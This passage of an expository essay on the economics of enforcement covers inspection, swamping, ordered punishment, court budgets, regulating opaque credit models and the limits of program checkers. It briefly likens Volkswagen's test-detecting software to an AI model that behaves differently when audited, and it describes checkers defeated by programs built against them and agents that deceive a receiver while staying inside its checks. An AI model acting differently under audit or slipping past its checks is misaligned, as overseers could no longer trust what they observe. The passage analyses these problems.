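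Firms can also make a place harder to inspect. American inspectors generally had to begin their work from outside a plant's fence, so a firm could keep them farther from its chimneys by buying the surrounding land. Others kept spotless areas for inspectors to find, making a sample less likely to include the one illegal outlet. In an earlier model, Heyes found that frequent inspections push firms towards methods that are hard to inspect, so an agency may do better with fewer and more thorough visits. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) show that higher fines also lead offenders to put more effort into avoiding detection, and that the lower risk of being caught can make a more serious offence worthwhile. In their model this can happen when the fine goes up by the same amount for every offence, but not when it rises more steeply with the seriousness of the offence.

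Someone who can tell when he is being checked can avoid detection by complying only then, even if checks are frequent. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every vehicle sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, and that manufacturers have to certify that their cars meet the emission standards. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

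The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later, Yacobucci (2015) wrote for the Congressional Research Service that Volkswagen had admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million American cars, which emitted pollutants at 10 to 40 times the standard. The Clean Air Act prohibits such software, which it calls a "defeat device".

Becker's inequality still applies to Volkswagen if d is the chance that a check reveals how the car normally behaves. That chance was close to zero however many laboratory tests the regulators ran, so a larger fine would have changed little. A different kind of measurement exposed the company. In 2014 a team from West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation cast doubt on how clean the cars were in everyday driving, and the two regulators then found the software, according to DieselNet's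 *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Inspectors facing this kind of exploitation need checks that look like ordinary use, and so do developers auditing an AI model during training if the model can tell an audit from its normal work.

### Why firms comply when violations would pay

The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that American firms had complied with environmental rules a good part of the time in the 1970s and 1980s, even though enforcement was weak. The EPA took no action against most of the violations it found, and the expected penalty for the firms it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying. Becker's inequality alone would predict that firms ignored most of the rules. Heyes calls this the Harrington paradox, describes it as perhaps the best-known empirical result in the field, and notes that researchers have seen the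 same pattern outside the United States.

Some of the paradox may come from agency statistics that overstate compliance. If auditors could overturn nearly all of the EPA's findings of compliance in 1979, it isn't certain how much compliance there was to explain. Few people think the statistics account for the whole paradox, though, and Harrington offered an explanation that still assumes firms are selfish and well informed. An agency deals with the same firms year after year, so it can inspect past violators more often and penalize them more heavily than firms in good standing, much as a criminal court takes previous convictions into account.

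This can produce compliance that looks irrational. Suppose a firm saves 10 a month by violating. The agency inspects firms in good standing one month in ten, and if it finds a violation, it moves the firm to a watch list without fining it. It inspects listed firms one month in five and fines violators 40. A listed firm returns to good standing if an inspection finds it complying.

The firm does best to comply while it is on the watch list, get off after about five months, and then violate for about ten months until the agency catches it again. This earns it an average of 6.7 a month. Becker's inequality seems to imply that the firm should violate on the list too, since the expected fine there is 8 a month and violating saves it 10. But then it would stay on the list for good and make only 2 a month. Under the better strategy, the firm complies a third of the time without ever paying a fine,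 and the agency inspects it in fewer than one month in seven. If the agency spread the same inspections evenly and fined every violator 40, the expected fine would be 5.3 a month and the firm would never comply.

The watch list works because firms want to return to good standing, and they want to only because firms in good standing can commit many violations without being punished. Targeting inspections this way therefore produces a lot of compliance with few inspections, but not full compliance. It also works only on firms that care about the future, so it has little effect on a company that is about to close.

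Other explanations drop the assumption that firms are selfish or well informed. Some managers may simply want to obey the law or protect the environment. Heyes doubts that this explains much, because competitors can undercut a firm that gives up profit, and he thinks that apparently voluntary compliance often benefits firms in ways nobody has measured. Managers may also overestimate their chances of getting caught. There is good evidence that taxpayers misjudge how likely an audit is, but the evidence for polluters is only anecdotal.

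The evidence is better for penalties other than the fine. One study that Heyes cites estimated that damage to reputation made up 86 percent of the total penalty for an environmental prosecution in the United States. If the same were true in the inspection game, a fine of 40 would mean a total penalty of about 286, and one check in 28 would be enough to deter a violation that gains 10. Agencies also make deals. An agency may overlook a problem at one of a firm's plants if the firm does more than the rules require at another. Researchers who spent time inside British and American agencies found deals of this sort.

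The explanations based on reputation, deals and watch lists all keep Becker's inequality but change what counts as the penalty. If they are right, the paradox is mostly a warning against calculating the penalty from official fines. However, if unmeasured penalties can be added until the theory fits, no firm's behavior can contradict it. The watch list explanation is easier to test than most of the others, since an agency's files record whom it inspected and why.

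Whether agencies should be stricter with past violators is a separate question. *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) argues that American water regulators are too strict with them. Large industrial plants report their own discharges under the Clean Water Act, so regulators can detect violations fairly easily, but imposing a penalty takes staff time, negotiation and political capital. Threatening a plant that rarely offends takes little effort because the regulator seldom has to carry out the threat. Frequent violators responded more strongly to the threat of penalties, but a little more enforcement effort would have prevented ten times as many violations if directed at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones.

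This doesn't refute Harrington's account of why firms comply, because models like his assume that fines cost the agency nothing to impose and that the law caps them. The water regulators' fines, however, were costly to impose and never came near the legal maximum. These regulators had a limited capacity to punish, and the plants that violated most often used up the most of it.

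## When there are more violations than the enforcer can punish

An enforcer who sees every violation may still be unable to punish them all. Suppose 100 people would each gain 10 by breaking a rule, and the enforcer can impose at most 10 penalties of 40 each. If n people break the rule, and n is at least 10, the enforcer punishes 10 of them at random. Each violator then has a 10/n chance of being punished and an expected penalty of 400/n, which is less than the gain of 10 once more than 40 people break the rule. The chance of punishment in Becker's inequality therefore depends on how many other people break the rule.

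| Violators | Each one's risk | Expected penalty | Average result of violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain | 40 | −30 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 20 | −10 |
| 40 | 1 in 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 in 6 | 6.7 | +3.3 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 4 | +6 |

If everyone complies, a lone violator is certain to be punished and loses 30, so nobody wants to violate. If everyone violates, each person gains 6 on average and would give that up by complying. Both situations sustain themselves with the same people, rule and enforcer, and the tipping point between them is 40 violators. If people expect this month to be like the last one, a month with 35 violators leads to everyone complying, and a month with 45 leads to everyone violating.

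The crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman used the term "swamping" for the way a rise in violations lowers each violator's risk of punishment when the enforcer can punish only a limited number. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) compares offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers, and calls this the logic behind a riot. An enforcer that has lost control also punishes more than one that has kept it. In the example, the enforcer gives 10 penalties a month when everyone violates and none when everyone complies.

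The tipping point is the number of punishments times the penalty, divided by the gain, or 10 × 40 / 10 = 40. Doubling the penalty raises it to 80, and with a penalty above 100, universal violation can't last. Harsher penalties help here, unlike in Tsebelis's inspection game, because the enforcer doesn't respond by punishing fewer people. But the law often caps penalties. The American tax authority, for example, can audit fewer than 1 percent of returns a year, and the penalty for negligently under-reporting income is only 20 percent of the unpaid tax (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022, *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*).

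The alternative is to make more punishments available. With 26 instead of 10, violating would lose money even if all 100 people did it, so they would stop and the enforcer would not have to punish anyone. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer worked out this argument in a 2009 article, using game theory and Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with random variation. The article's abstract appears in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), and Kleiman summarises the results for a general audience in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They found that greater capacity can reduce the amount of punishment as well as the number of violations, and that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect. If the enforcer borrowed enough staff for 26 punishments until people were complying again, the original 10 would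 then be enough to keep them complying.

### Punishing in a known order

Kleiman and Kilmer's third result applies to enforcers who can't get extra staff even for a month. Kleiman illustrates it with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has an even chance of being punished, so the expected cost is $7.50, less than the cost of complying. Al chooses first and knows that Bob will violate if Al does, so both violate and the enforcer punishes one of them.

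Now the enforcer announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al complies, because violating would cost him $15 for certain. Bob would then be punished if he violated, so he complies too. Violations fall from two per round to zero, and punishments from one to zero, with no increase in the enforcer's capacity.

In the group of 100, the enforcer could number everyone and promise to punish the lowest-numbered violators first. Persons 1 to 10 face certain punishment if they violate, whatever the others do, so they comply. Persons 11 to 20 can infer that all 10 punishments are now available for them, so they comply too, and the same reasoning extends to person 100. Chassang and colleagues prove the general result for a tax office that can collect by force from only a fraction of those who owe. If the office picks its targets at random, there is an equilibrium in which everyone settles and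 another in which nobody does. If it follows a known order, the only equilibrium is the one in which everyone settles.

Kleiman and Kilmer call their version dynamic concentration. The enforcer focuses on a few offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to take on more. In their simulations, this could tip a group into compliance with less punishment than random enforcement, especially if the enforcer warned offenders first.

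The chain breaks when some people can't comply. Suppose a fifth of a large population can't, the enforcer has one punishment for every ten people, the gain from violating is 10, and the penalty is 40. According to a formula in the 2022 paper, the first half of the list will comply if they can. Those in the first half who can't will use up all the punishments, so the second half will violate. This is better than universal violation but worse than a lottery that is already working. If only the people who can't comply violate under a lottery, each has a one in two risk of punishment, which is more than enough to deter everyone else. An enforcer who still has control could therefore lose some of it by announcing an order of punishment.

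### Whether people know the order and respond to it

Person 100 complies only if he trusts ten steps of reasoning about the people ahead of him, but people in laboratory experiments rarely manage more than two or three. When Chassang and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory, enforcing in a known order raised more money than random enforcement only if participants could see their place in the queue change as others paid. Seeing this reduces the reasoning required, because someone who has watched 90 people settle doesn't need to predict that they will.

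The same economists took the idea to Jesús María, a fairly well-off district of Lima where about 30 percent of taxpayers fall behind at some point in the year. The district's strongest measure was garnishment, taking money from a debtor's bank account, but its staff could order only about 400 garnishments a month. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) describes an experiment with 13,432 people who had missed a payment in early 2021. The district handled half of them in its usual way, notifying everyone at once, sending most of them a legal writ and later garnishing mainly the largest debtors. It ranked the other half by how much money it expected to collect relative to the enforcement capacity required. Each week, the top 400 debtors had a deadline to pay before garnishment, on average about six weeks away. The next 400 had twelve weeks,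 and the rest had no deadline.

Over five months the ranked half paid 9.2 percent more, or 7.5 percent more after a correction for a few very large payments. The district made almost the same number of garnishments in each half, 533 and 531, and sent the ranked half about a third as many notices and writs.

The experiment is good evidence that ordering makes better use of a fixed number of punishments, but weaker evidence for the chain of reasoning behind the theory. Debtors in the top group paid much more readily, but a place in the second group had only a small effect, and people in the last group paid slightly less readily than they otherwise would have. People at the back of an announced order also learn that they are safe for now. Writs worked about as well as a place in the top group, although the district seldom followed them up, so many taxpayers can't have been calculating their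 real risk. Violation in Jesús María was also far from universal, since the district normally collected most of what it was owed in the end, and the experiment didn't test whether an order can tip a whole population back into compliance.

People also have to believe the threat. Jesús María had refused to grant tax amnesties for two years, which probably helped. In theory, an enforcer should never threaten more people than it can punish, because it might have to break its word. Kapon and colleagues found reasons to relax this rule when people are slow to pay. They imagine a city that can collect by force from 20 people every ten days, over 50 days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, 100 people settle. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60 percent pay, 150 settle, and the city can still collect by force from the 20 in each batch who refuse.

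Kleiman wants enforcers to deliver threats in person where they can, because a threat deters only people who notice it. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment that supports him. Participants who played enforcers chose to monitor more when the sanction was higher, but those who played potential offenders didn't infer from the higher sanction that monitoring would increase. An enforcer who concentrates on a few offenders without telling them may therefore gain little deterrence.

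The remaining assumption is that people will accept unequal treatment. Under a numbered list, two people who did the same thing on the same day can be treated differently because of their numbers. Some legal systems would not allow this, though Peruvian law gives districts a fair amount of freedom in how they collect taxes. An enforcer can avoid much of the problem by ranking violations by time instead of people by name. In Kapon and colleagues' account of Operation Ceasefire, a programme against gang killings, the police publicly gave priority to homicides in the order in which they happened, so no gang wanted to commit the first. Every gang faced the same rule beforehand. But this works only if the enforcer can tell who went first, which the teacher couldn't do with half the class talking.

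### The evidence from focused deterrence

Operation Ceasefire, which began in Boston in the 1990s, became the model for a type of policing called focused deterrence. Police, social workers and local residents meet members of violent groups, tell them which acts the police will respond to and how, and offer help such as job training. If a member then shoots someone, the police act against the whole group.

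Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019), in *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, reviewed 24 evaluations of focused deterrence programmes, all but one of them American. Nineteen reported at least one notable fall in crime, and the average effect was moderate. But none of the 24 assigned people or places to the programme at random, and the more rigorous designs found smaller effects. They have since extended the review to 50 evaluations, nine of them randomised. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, report 23 percent less crime across all 50 and 16 percent less in the randomised trials. We would expect this gap if weaker designs overstate the programmes' effects, although the trials may also have tested different kinds of programme. A separate review, *Psychosocial Interventions Preventing Gang Related Crime Among Young People* (2025), also found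 that focused deterrence prevented gang violence.

There is now decent evidence that these programmes reduce crime. It is much less certain that they do so by setting the order of punishments, because every programme combines threats with services and pressure from neighbours, and the evaluations don't separate them. The 2026 review still calls for research on which parts matter. Kleiman cites a drug crackdown in High Point, North Carolina, as a sign that dynamic concentration can work in practice, but programmes like it had the smallest effects and the most trouble with implementation in the 2019 review.

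### Warnings and accidental slides into mass violation

A group can pass the tipping point without anyone meaning to break the rule. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, started from how the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority handles violations. When its inspectors find one, the authority usually sends the firm a letter, and prosecutes only if the firm still fails to comply. This looks too lenient to work. American environmental regulators were doing much the same when Harrington noticed his paradox.

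In Nyborg and Telle's model, the regulator has a fixed budget for prosecutions, and the less it spends on a case, the smaller the penalty it wins. In one of their examples, there are 1,000 firms, and the budget is large enough to make violations unprofitable as long as no more than ten firms commit them. Every firm intends to comply, but each has a 0.8 percent chance per period of failing by mistake, perhaps because an employee skips a procedure, so eight firms fail in an average period. If more than ten fail, which has an 18 percent chance of happening, penalties drop below the cost of complying. Firms expect the next period's penalties to be equally low, so they all stop complying. The chance that the regulator keeps control for 15 periods is below 5 percent.

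A warning gives each firm a second chance to comply, so the regulator has to prosecute only firms that fail twice in a row. The chance that a given firm does so is 0.8 percent of 0.8 percent, or about one in 16,000, and the chance that more than ten firms do so in the same period is 1.7 × 10⁻²¹. Firms don't gain by waiting for the warning, because they then have to pay to prove that they have fixed the violation.

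That last number depends on firms making their mistakes independently. A confusing new regulation could lead hundreds of firms to break the rule at once, and some of them would misread the warning too. The model also has the regulator inspect every firm in every period. If the regulator missed most violations, a firm could break the rule until it received a warning, and Nyborg and Telle accept that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem. Their case for preventing widespread violation is still strong, because reversing it is so expensive. In a version of the example without mistakes, a budget of just over $10,000 is enough to keep 1,000 firms compliant, and the regulator wouldn't have to spend it. Once all the firms are violating, it takes more than $10 million to bring them back into compliance.

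A large number of violations can also weaken informal penalties. A newspaper may give a full page to the only polluter taken to court that year, but it won't give one to each of four hundred. If damage to reputation makes up most of the penalty for polluting, as a study cited by Heyes estimated, firms could lose much of their reason to comply even while the regulator still has the money to punish them.

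### When more enforcement makes crime worse

In the models so far, people either comply or violate, and extra enforcement capacity can only help. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, add a choice between minor and serious crimes, and find that extra capacity can then make serious crime more common.

In their model, the enforcer can carry out a fixed number of investigations and uses them on the people who seem to have committed the worst crimes, though its information is imperfect. Suppose it can investigate one person in ten. A minor crime gains 36 and carries a penalty of 20 if investigated, and a serious crime gains 72 and carries a penalty of 40. If all ten people commit minor crimes, each has a one-in-ten chance of being investigated and comes out 34 ahead on average. If one of them commits a serious crime instead, he stands out. When the enforcer's information is good,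 he is almost certain to be investigated and comes out only about 32 ahead, so people stick to minor crimes.

If the enforcer can instead carry out one investigation for every four people, the expected penalty for a minor crime rises from 2 to 5, and its average profit falls to 31. The serious offender was already certain to be investigated, so he still makes 32, which gives people a reason to switch to serious crime.

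The result assumes that people settle on the least harmful pattern of crime that can sustain itself, and Bond and Hagerty prove it only for some penalties and for sufficiently good information. The same increase in capacity also makes it more likely that nobody commits any crime. The result doesn't imply that police forces should shrink. An enforcer with extra money could spend it on better information about whom to investigate, which always reduces crime in the same setting. For example, it could put officers on foot where residents will talk to them.

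Bond and Hagerty's main result concerns the opposite situation, a crime wave in which everyone commits serious crimes because everyone else does. The enforcer can then reduce crime by lowering the penalty for minor crimes, up to a point. A person who switches to a minor crime is unlikely to be investigated while others commit serious ones, and a lighter penalty makes the switch more attractive. Once universal serious crime can no longer sustain itself, some groups end up committing no crime. However, the model rules out announced orders because its enforcer must ignore who the suspects are. We therefore can't use it to judge whether dynamic concentration would work better.

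### Drift and deliberate overload

Most of the swamping described so far is unplanned. People notice that others are getting away with something and join in, and nobody needs to want the result. Economists have called widespread non-payment of taxes that sustains itself in this way a "tax riot", though it needs no crowd or leader. People who join in because punishment has become less likely are exploiting the enforcer, but the Norwegian firms whose employees skipped a procedure are not.

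Deliberate overload requires people to agree to act together. In the example with 100 people, anyone who violates alone loses 30, but 60 people who violate together gain 3.3 each on average. They could also remove the individual risk by sharing the penalties. If all 100 violate and split the 10 penalties equally, each loses 4 and keeps 6. An organised group can pass 40 violators on the first day, while a group that drifts into overload gets there only after enough mistakes or bad luck. Warnings help prevent mistakes but do little about a group that has already decided to ignore them.

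Such an agreement can break up if people know the order in which the enforcer will punish them. Person 100 knows that the enforcer will never reach him, so he is better off violating and keeping his 4. If he leaves the pool, the others pay more, and the next person from the back has the same reason to leave. Eventually the people at the front have to pay their own penalties, so they do better to comply. Under a lottery, nobody knows in advance who will be punished, so pooling can be in everyone's interest when they agree to it.

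In *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering*, Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl (2023) prove a similar result for traffic fines. In Prague, more than 100,000 minor offences lapse every year because officials don't get to them in time, so many drivers ignore the small fine that would settle the matter. The paper proposes putting offenders in a public queue and starting legal proceedings against those who have paid the least. Suppose a group agrees to pay nothing and share the costs. If some members escape proceedings, they would rather not contribute. If all of them face proceedings, each would have done better to pay the fine.

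The proof counts only money, but loyalty or fear of the other members can keep someone in a pool that costs him more than it saves. An order of punishment may also encourage people to resist together if those further back see it as a list of future targets. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an attacker who takes on two victims in turn. The second victim stays out if he thinks he will probably be left alone, but if an attack on him is likely enough, the two resist together in every equilibrium. Unlike those victims, people in a punishment queue can avoid punishment by complying. A queue is therefore most likely to unite people against the enforcer when many of them can't comply, as when taxpayers don't have the money.

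## When judging a case costs more than the enforcer can spend

A tax office usually knows who hasn't paid but can't punish them all. A court hearing an accident claim can award damages, but it may not know whether the defendant broke a rule. To find out, it has to hold a trial, which takes time it could spend on other cases. In *Trial Court Budgets, the Enforcer's Dilemma, and the Rule of Law*, Baker and Malani (2014) argue that a court that spends its time sensibly will weaken the rule it applies, a problem they call the enforcer's dilemma.

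### The enforcer's dilemma

The main example is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Under a standard test, the Hand formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose that after a snowfall, an unshovelled pavement outside a shop has a one-in-five chance of causing an accident that costs $150, so the expected harm is $30. Shovelling costs the owner $5 half of the time and $50 the other half. An owner who skips the $5 job is negligent, and one who skips the $50 job is not. The owner knows the cost, but the court can learn it only by spending $10 on a trial. The court counts clearing a negligent owner as a loss of $25 and holding a blameless one liable as a loss of $20.

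If the court tries every case, an owner who skips the $5 job can expect to pay $30 in damages, so every owner who can shovel for $5 does. Accidents then happen only where shovelling would have cost $50, and none of those owners is negligent. The court can work this out before any trial, so it dismisses the claims rather than spend $10 a case to confirm it. But owners who expect a dismissal won't shovel even for $5. Half of the accidents are then due to negligence, and trials become worth their cost again.

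As in the inspection game, the only stable outcome is a mixture. The court tries one case in six and dismisses the rest, and owners skip cheap shovelling two-thirds of the time. At these rates neither side can gain by changing:

owner: 1/5 × 1/6 × $150 = $5

court: 2/5 × $25 = $10

An owner who skips the cheap job of shovelling faces expected damages of $5, which is what the job would have cost. Two in five accidents that reach the court involve negligence, so dismissing a claim costs the court $10 on average, the same as a trial.

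The court and passers-by would do better if the court could bind itself to try every case, and the owners would be no worse off. Without that commitment, five-sixths of pavements go unshovelled on average instead of half. Accidents rise by two-thirds, and so do the court's combined losses from trials and mistakes. The court can't reach the better outcome because it decides whether to hold a trial after the accident, when a trial can no longer affect whether the owner shovelled. Under the unlimited-capacity test, the owners who skip the $5 job are exploiting the enforcer, since a court with free trials would hold all of them liable.

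The mixture also means that one owner can get a trial while another who did the same thing gets a dismissal. Here a single fair-minded judge would produce this inconsistency, which people often blame on judges having different views.

Economists had already noticed that people who bring lawsuits face a similar problem, because suing someone who is probably blameless wastes money. One proposed remedy was to subsidise lawsuits, but Baker and Malani show that subsidies only move the problem to the court.

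They also reject higher damages, arguing that a $1,000 penalty would make owners shovel even when it costs $50. That would happen only if the court sometimes held blameless owners liable, which it never does in the stable outcome. Their equations instead support the objection Tsebelis raised about fines. At $1,000, the court needs to try only one case in 40 to keep owners indifferent between shovelling and not, and owners still skip cheap shovelling two-thirds of the time.

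An appeal court could punish trial judges for dismissing cases too early, but its time is also limited. If it reviewed every dismissal carefully, trial judges would stop dismissing cases too early, and careful review would no longer be worth the effort. A flat ban on dismissing negligence claims would cause delays, which could eventually outweigh the benefit of the extra care.

Rules that make cases easy to judge avoid the dilemma. Under strict liability, an owner pays for any accident on the pavement, however careful he was. The court only has to confirm that the accident happened, so it has no reason to investigate less than it should. In the example, owners would still shovel when it cost $5 and not when it cost $50. But those who reasonably skipped the $50 job would have to pay for accidents, much as Schauer's careful driver gets a ticket for doing 70 on an empty road.

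The argument assumes that judges draw conclusions from the kinds of cases they receive, that they find effort burdensome, and that they can't commit themselves in advance. There is reasonable evidence for the first assumption. American judges, for example, have long given less scrutiny to prisoners' petitions against their detention, partly because prisoners have little to lose by filing weak ones. There is much less evidence that courts end up in the predicted mixture. Baker and Malani cite a sample of disputes over vaguely worded contracts, in which courts enforced 34 agreements and refused to enforce 55. This fits their prediction, but the courts may have ruled differently simply because the agreements differed. The third assumption may also fail, since a judge who feels bound to examine every case on its facts has in effect made a commitment in advance. Baker and Malani doubt that many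 judges could keep to it. Anyone who checks work that is usually good knows the temptation to skim, including people who rate an AI model's answers under time pressure.

### Banning what the regulator can't understand

Strict liability saves the court money by removing the expensive question. A regulator can do something similar by banning any decision procedure too complicated for it to understand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares such a ban with allowing complicated procedures and judging them by a short description.

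Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model that uses hundreds of facts about each person. The regulator wants smaller differences between the scores of majority and minority applicants, but the model is too large for it to understand. Under a ban on such models, the lender may use only a formula with a few variables, which the regulator can read in full and control. Under the other policy, the lender may use any model, but the regulator sees a summary of how the scores vary with a few variables and sets requirements that the summary must meet.

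A lender judged by a summary will satisfy the regulator on the variables in the summary and do as it likes with the rest. Similarly, a hiring manager might score applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their work history. If the company sees only how degrees affect the scores, it can control that part, but the manager can still penalise gaps, which can put women at a disadvantage if they have more of them.

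To compare the two policies, let f be the scoring rule the lender would choose if left alone and f* the rule the regulator would choose. A ban loses whatever part of f* is too complicated for a simple formula. A summary misses whatever part of the disagreement, f − f*, its variables don't capture. The regulator therefore does better with a summary when

error in describing (f − f*) < error in describing f*

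where each error is the average squared difference left over after the best simple description. If good lending decisions are complicated and the two sides disagree about something narrow, the regulator should allow complicated models. A ban is better when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when a simple formula does nearly as well as a complicated one.

Sometimes the two sides disagree only about which people matter most. A hospital and a software company may care about different groups of patients but agree on how likely any given patient is to be ill. A flexible enough model can then work well for both, and restricting it to a simple formula makes it worse for both.

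Blattner and colleagues also find that a summary helps the regulator more when it contains the variables that explain the disagreement. Many existing tools instead pick the variables that explain most of a model's output. In the hiring example, the company should ask about gaps in the work history even if degrees have more influence on the scores.

The test used about 300,000 American credit files, with 518 variables for each person. The approval gap in the table is how much more often the model approved majority applicants than minority ones. The simple formulas and the summaries each used five variables.

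| Credit model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restrictions | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple formula chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple formula chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, summary aimed at the disagreement | about 0 | 0.1031 |

With either summary, the complex model was fairer by this measure and more accurate than the simple formulas. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the regulator cared only about how well the scores would hold up in a recession.

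These results depend on the regulator getting an accurate summary and knowing exactly where it disagrees with the lender. If the lender had an aim the regulator hadn't thought of, it could pursue that aim through the other 513 variables. The comparison also holds the regulator's capacity fixed, though the regulator might learn to read more of the model, perhaps with AI tools of its own.

### What a program checker can establish

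*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that an enforcer cannot judge every computer program correctly, however much time it has. In the paper's setup, a gatekeeper receives programs, for instance from an AI assistant, and has to decide from the code whether each one may run. The rule has the form "never do X", where X is a forbidden operation such as opening a safe.

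If programs can run for any length of time, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program in isolation until it tries to open the safe. But no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies. A program that has run for a million steps without opening the safe may open it on the next one, and reading the code doesn't always show whether it will. For example, a short program could check each even number from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program complies only if no such number exists. That claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

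The general proof uses the same trick. For any calculation, someone can write a program that carries it out and then opens the safe. The program is safe exactly when the calculation never ends. A method that certified all the safe programs and no others could therefore identify every calculation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

Some rules are even harder to judge, such as a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. The gatekeeper can't always confirm violations of this rule either, because a customer who has waited for a million steps may be about to get an answer. The unlimited-capacity test relies on a hypothetical enforcer that understands every act, but no computer could be that enforcer for rules like these.

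If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can check any program by running it in isolation for T steps. Judging the code without running it for that long would save computation, but no quick checker can be right about every program.

To see why, suppose someone has built a quick checker that is never wrong. We can then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. If the checker answers "safe", the program opens the safe. If it answers "unsafe", the program does nothing. The checker is wrong in both cases. It can avoid being wrong only by taking so long that the program runs out of time before it can act on the answer. A checker that is always right must therefore run for close to the whole time limit on some programs, give or take a constant factor that depends on the computer.

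Pérez-Acle built these programs for eight checkers and tried each at eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit, were wrong every time.

This is a worst case, because someone has to write the program with a particular checker in mind. To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, between 4 and 24 instructions long. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation within the first few steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

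Random instructions don't resemble the software people write, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many unsafe programs a real gatekeeper would miss. But the figures do show that a short check can fail on every program designed to defeat it, even if it has an excellent record on other programs.

A gatekeeper that has to be both quick and safe can refuse some harmless programs. Linux, for example, lets small programs run inside its core only if its checker can prove them safe. Like a ban on complicated credit models, this has a drawback. Pérez-Acle tested every possible machine of a very simple kind, admitting only those that didn't contain the forbidden operation. This let through 72 percent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47 percent of those with five.

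### Exploiting a shallow model of other agents

An enforcer can also misjudge conduct because it can't follow the reasoning behind it. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study this with simulated players, none of them language models, that differ in how deeply they model one another. The simplest players react to what happens without modelling anyone. Players one level up assume that everyone else is that simple, and players two levels up can simulate the beliefs of the players below them.

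In a bargaining game with twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money each round, and the receiver accepts or rejects it. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. The receiver resembles an enforcer because it can punish mean offers by rejecting them, though it isn't applying a stated rule.

The receiver assumes that the sender is either simple and selfish or making offers at random. If it believes the sender is selfish, it rejects low offers until they improve. If it believes the offers are random, it accepts any offer, because rejecting one wouldn't affect the next. A sender that can simulate this reasoning starts with a fairly high offer, which a simple selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply. The low offers don't change the receiver's conclusion,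 because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. On average, the sender keeps between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expects it to.

The receiver can't work out what the sender is doing, because that would require modelling someone who is modelling the receiver. But it can notice that something is wrong. In Alon and colleagues' model, the receiver compares both the pattern of offers and its total winnings with what it would expect from each kind of sender it knows about. If no known kind fits, it rejects every offer from then on.

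These rejections cost the receiver money too, but a sender that can predict them has a reason to avoid them. In the simulations, deceptive senders varied their offers more and gave away more money, which narrowed the gap between the players. A sender that valued only the money it kept beyond half stopped deceiving unless the checks were lenient.

The threat works because the receiver is built to carry it out. A receiver that could reconsider in each round would rather take a small offer than nothing, just as a court would rather dismiss a case than hold a trial that can't change what has already happened.

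The checks can also lose the receiver money. Strict settings flag some senders whose offers really are random, so the receiver turns down money it could have had. Under looser settings, a sender that is content with a smaller share can keep posing as random while staying just inside the limits. Once the remaining offers that would pass the checks are no longer profitable, it makes one that ends the cooperation. Under some settings, the receiver earned less than half of what it did without checks. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

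Their receiver also knows every kind of simple sender in advance, so a sender that fits none of them is probably a deeper player. Real enforcers have no such list, and one that treated all unfamiliar behaviour as deception would punish honest people for being unusual.

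## When rules are revised more slowly than they are exploited

An enforcer that recognises an exploit may still have to allow it because the rule's wording does. The rule then needs a patch, which is a change made to stop a known exploit. Patching takes time, because a legislature has to notice the exploit, work out what harm it does, agree on new wording and bring it into force. People keep benefiting from the exploit until the patch takes effect, and then they start looking for another.

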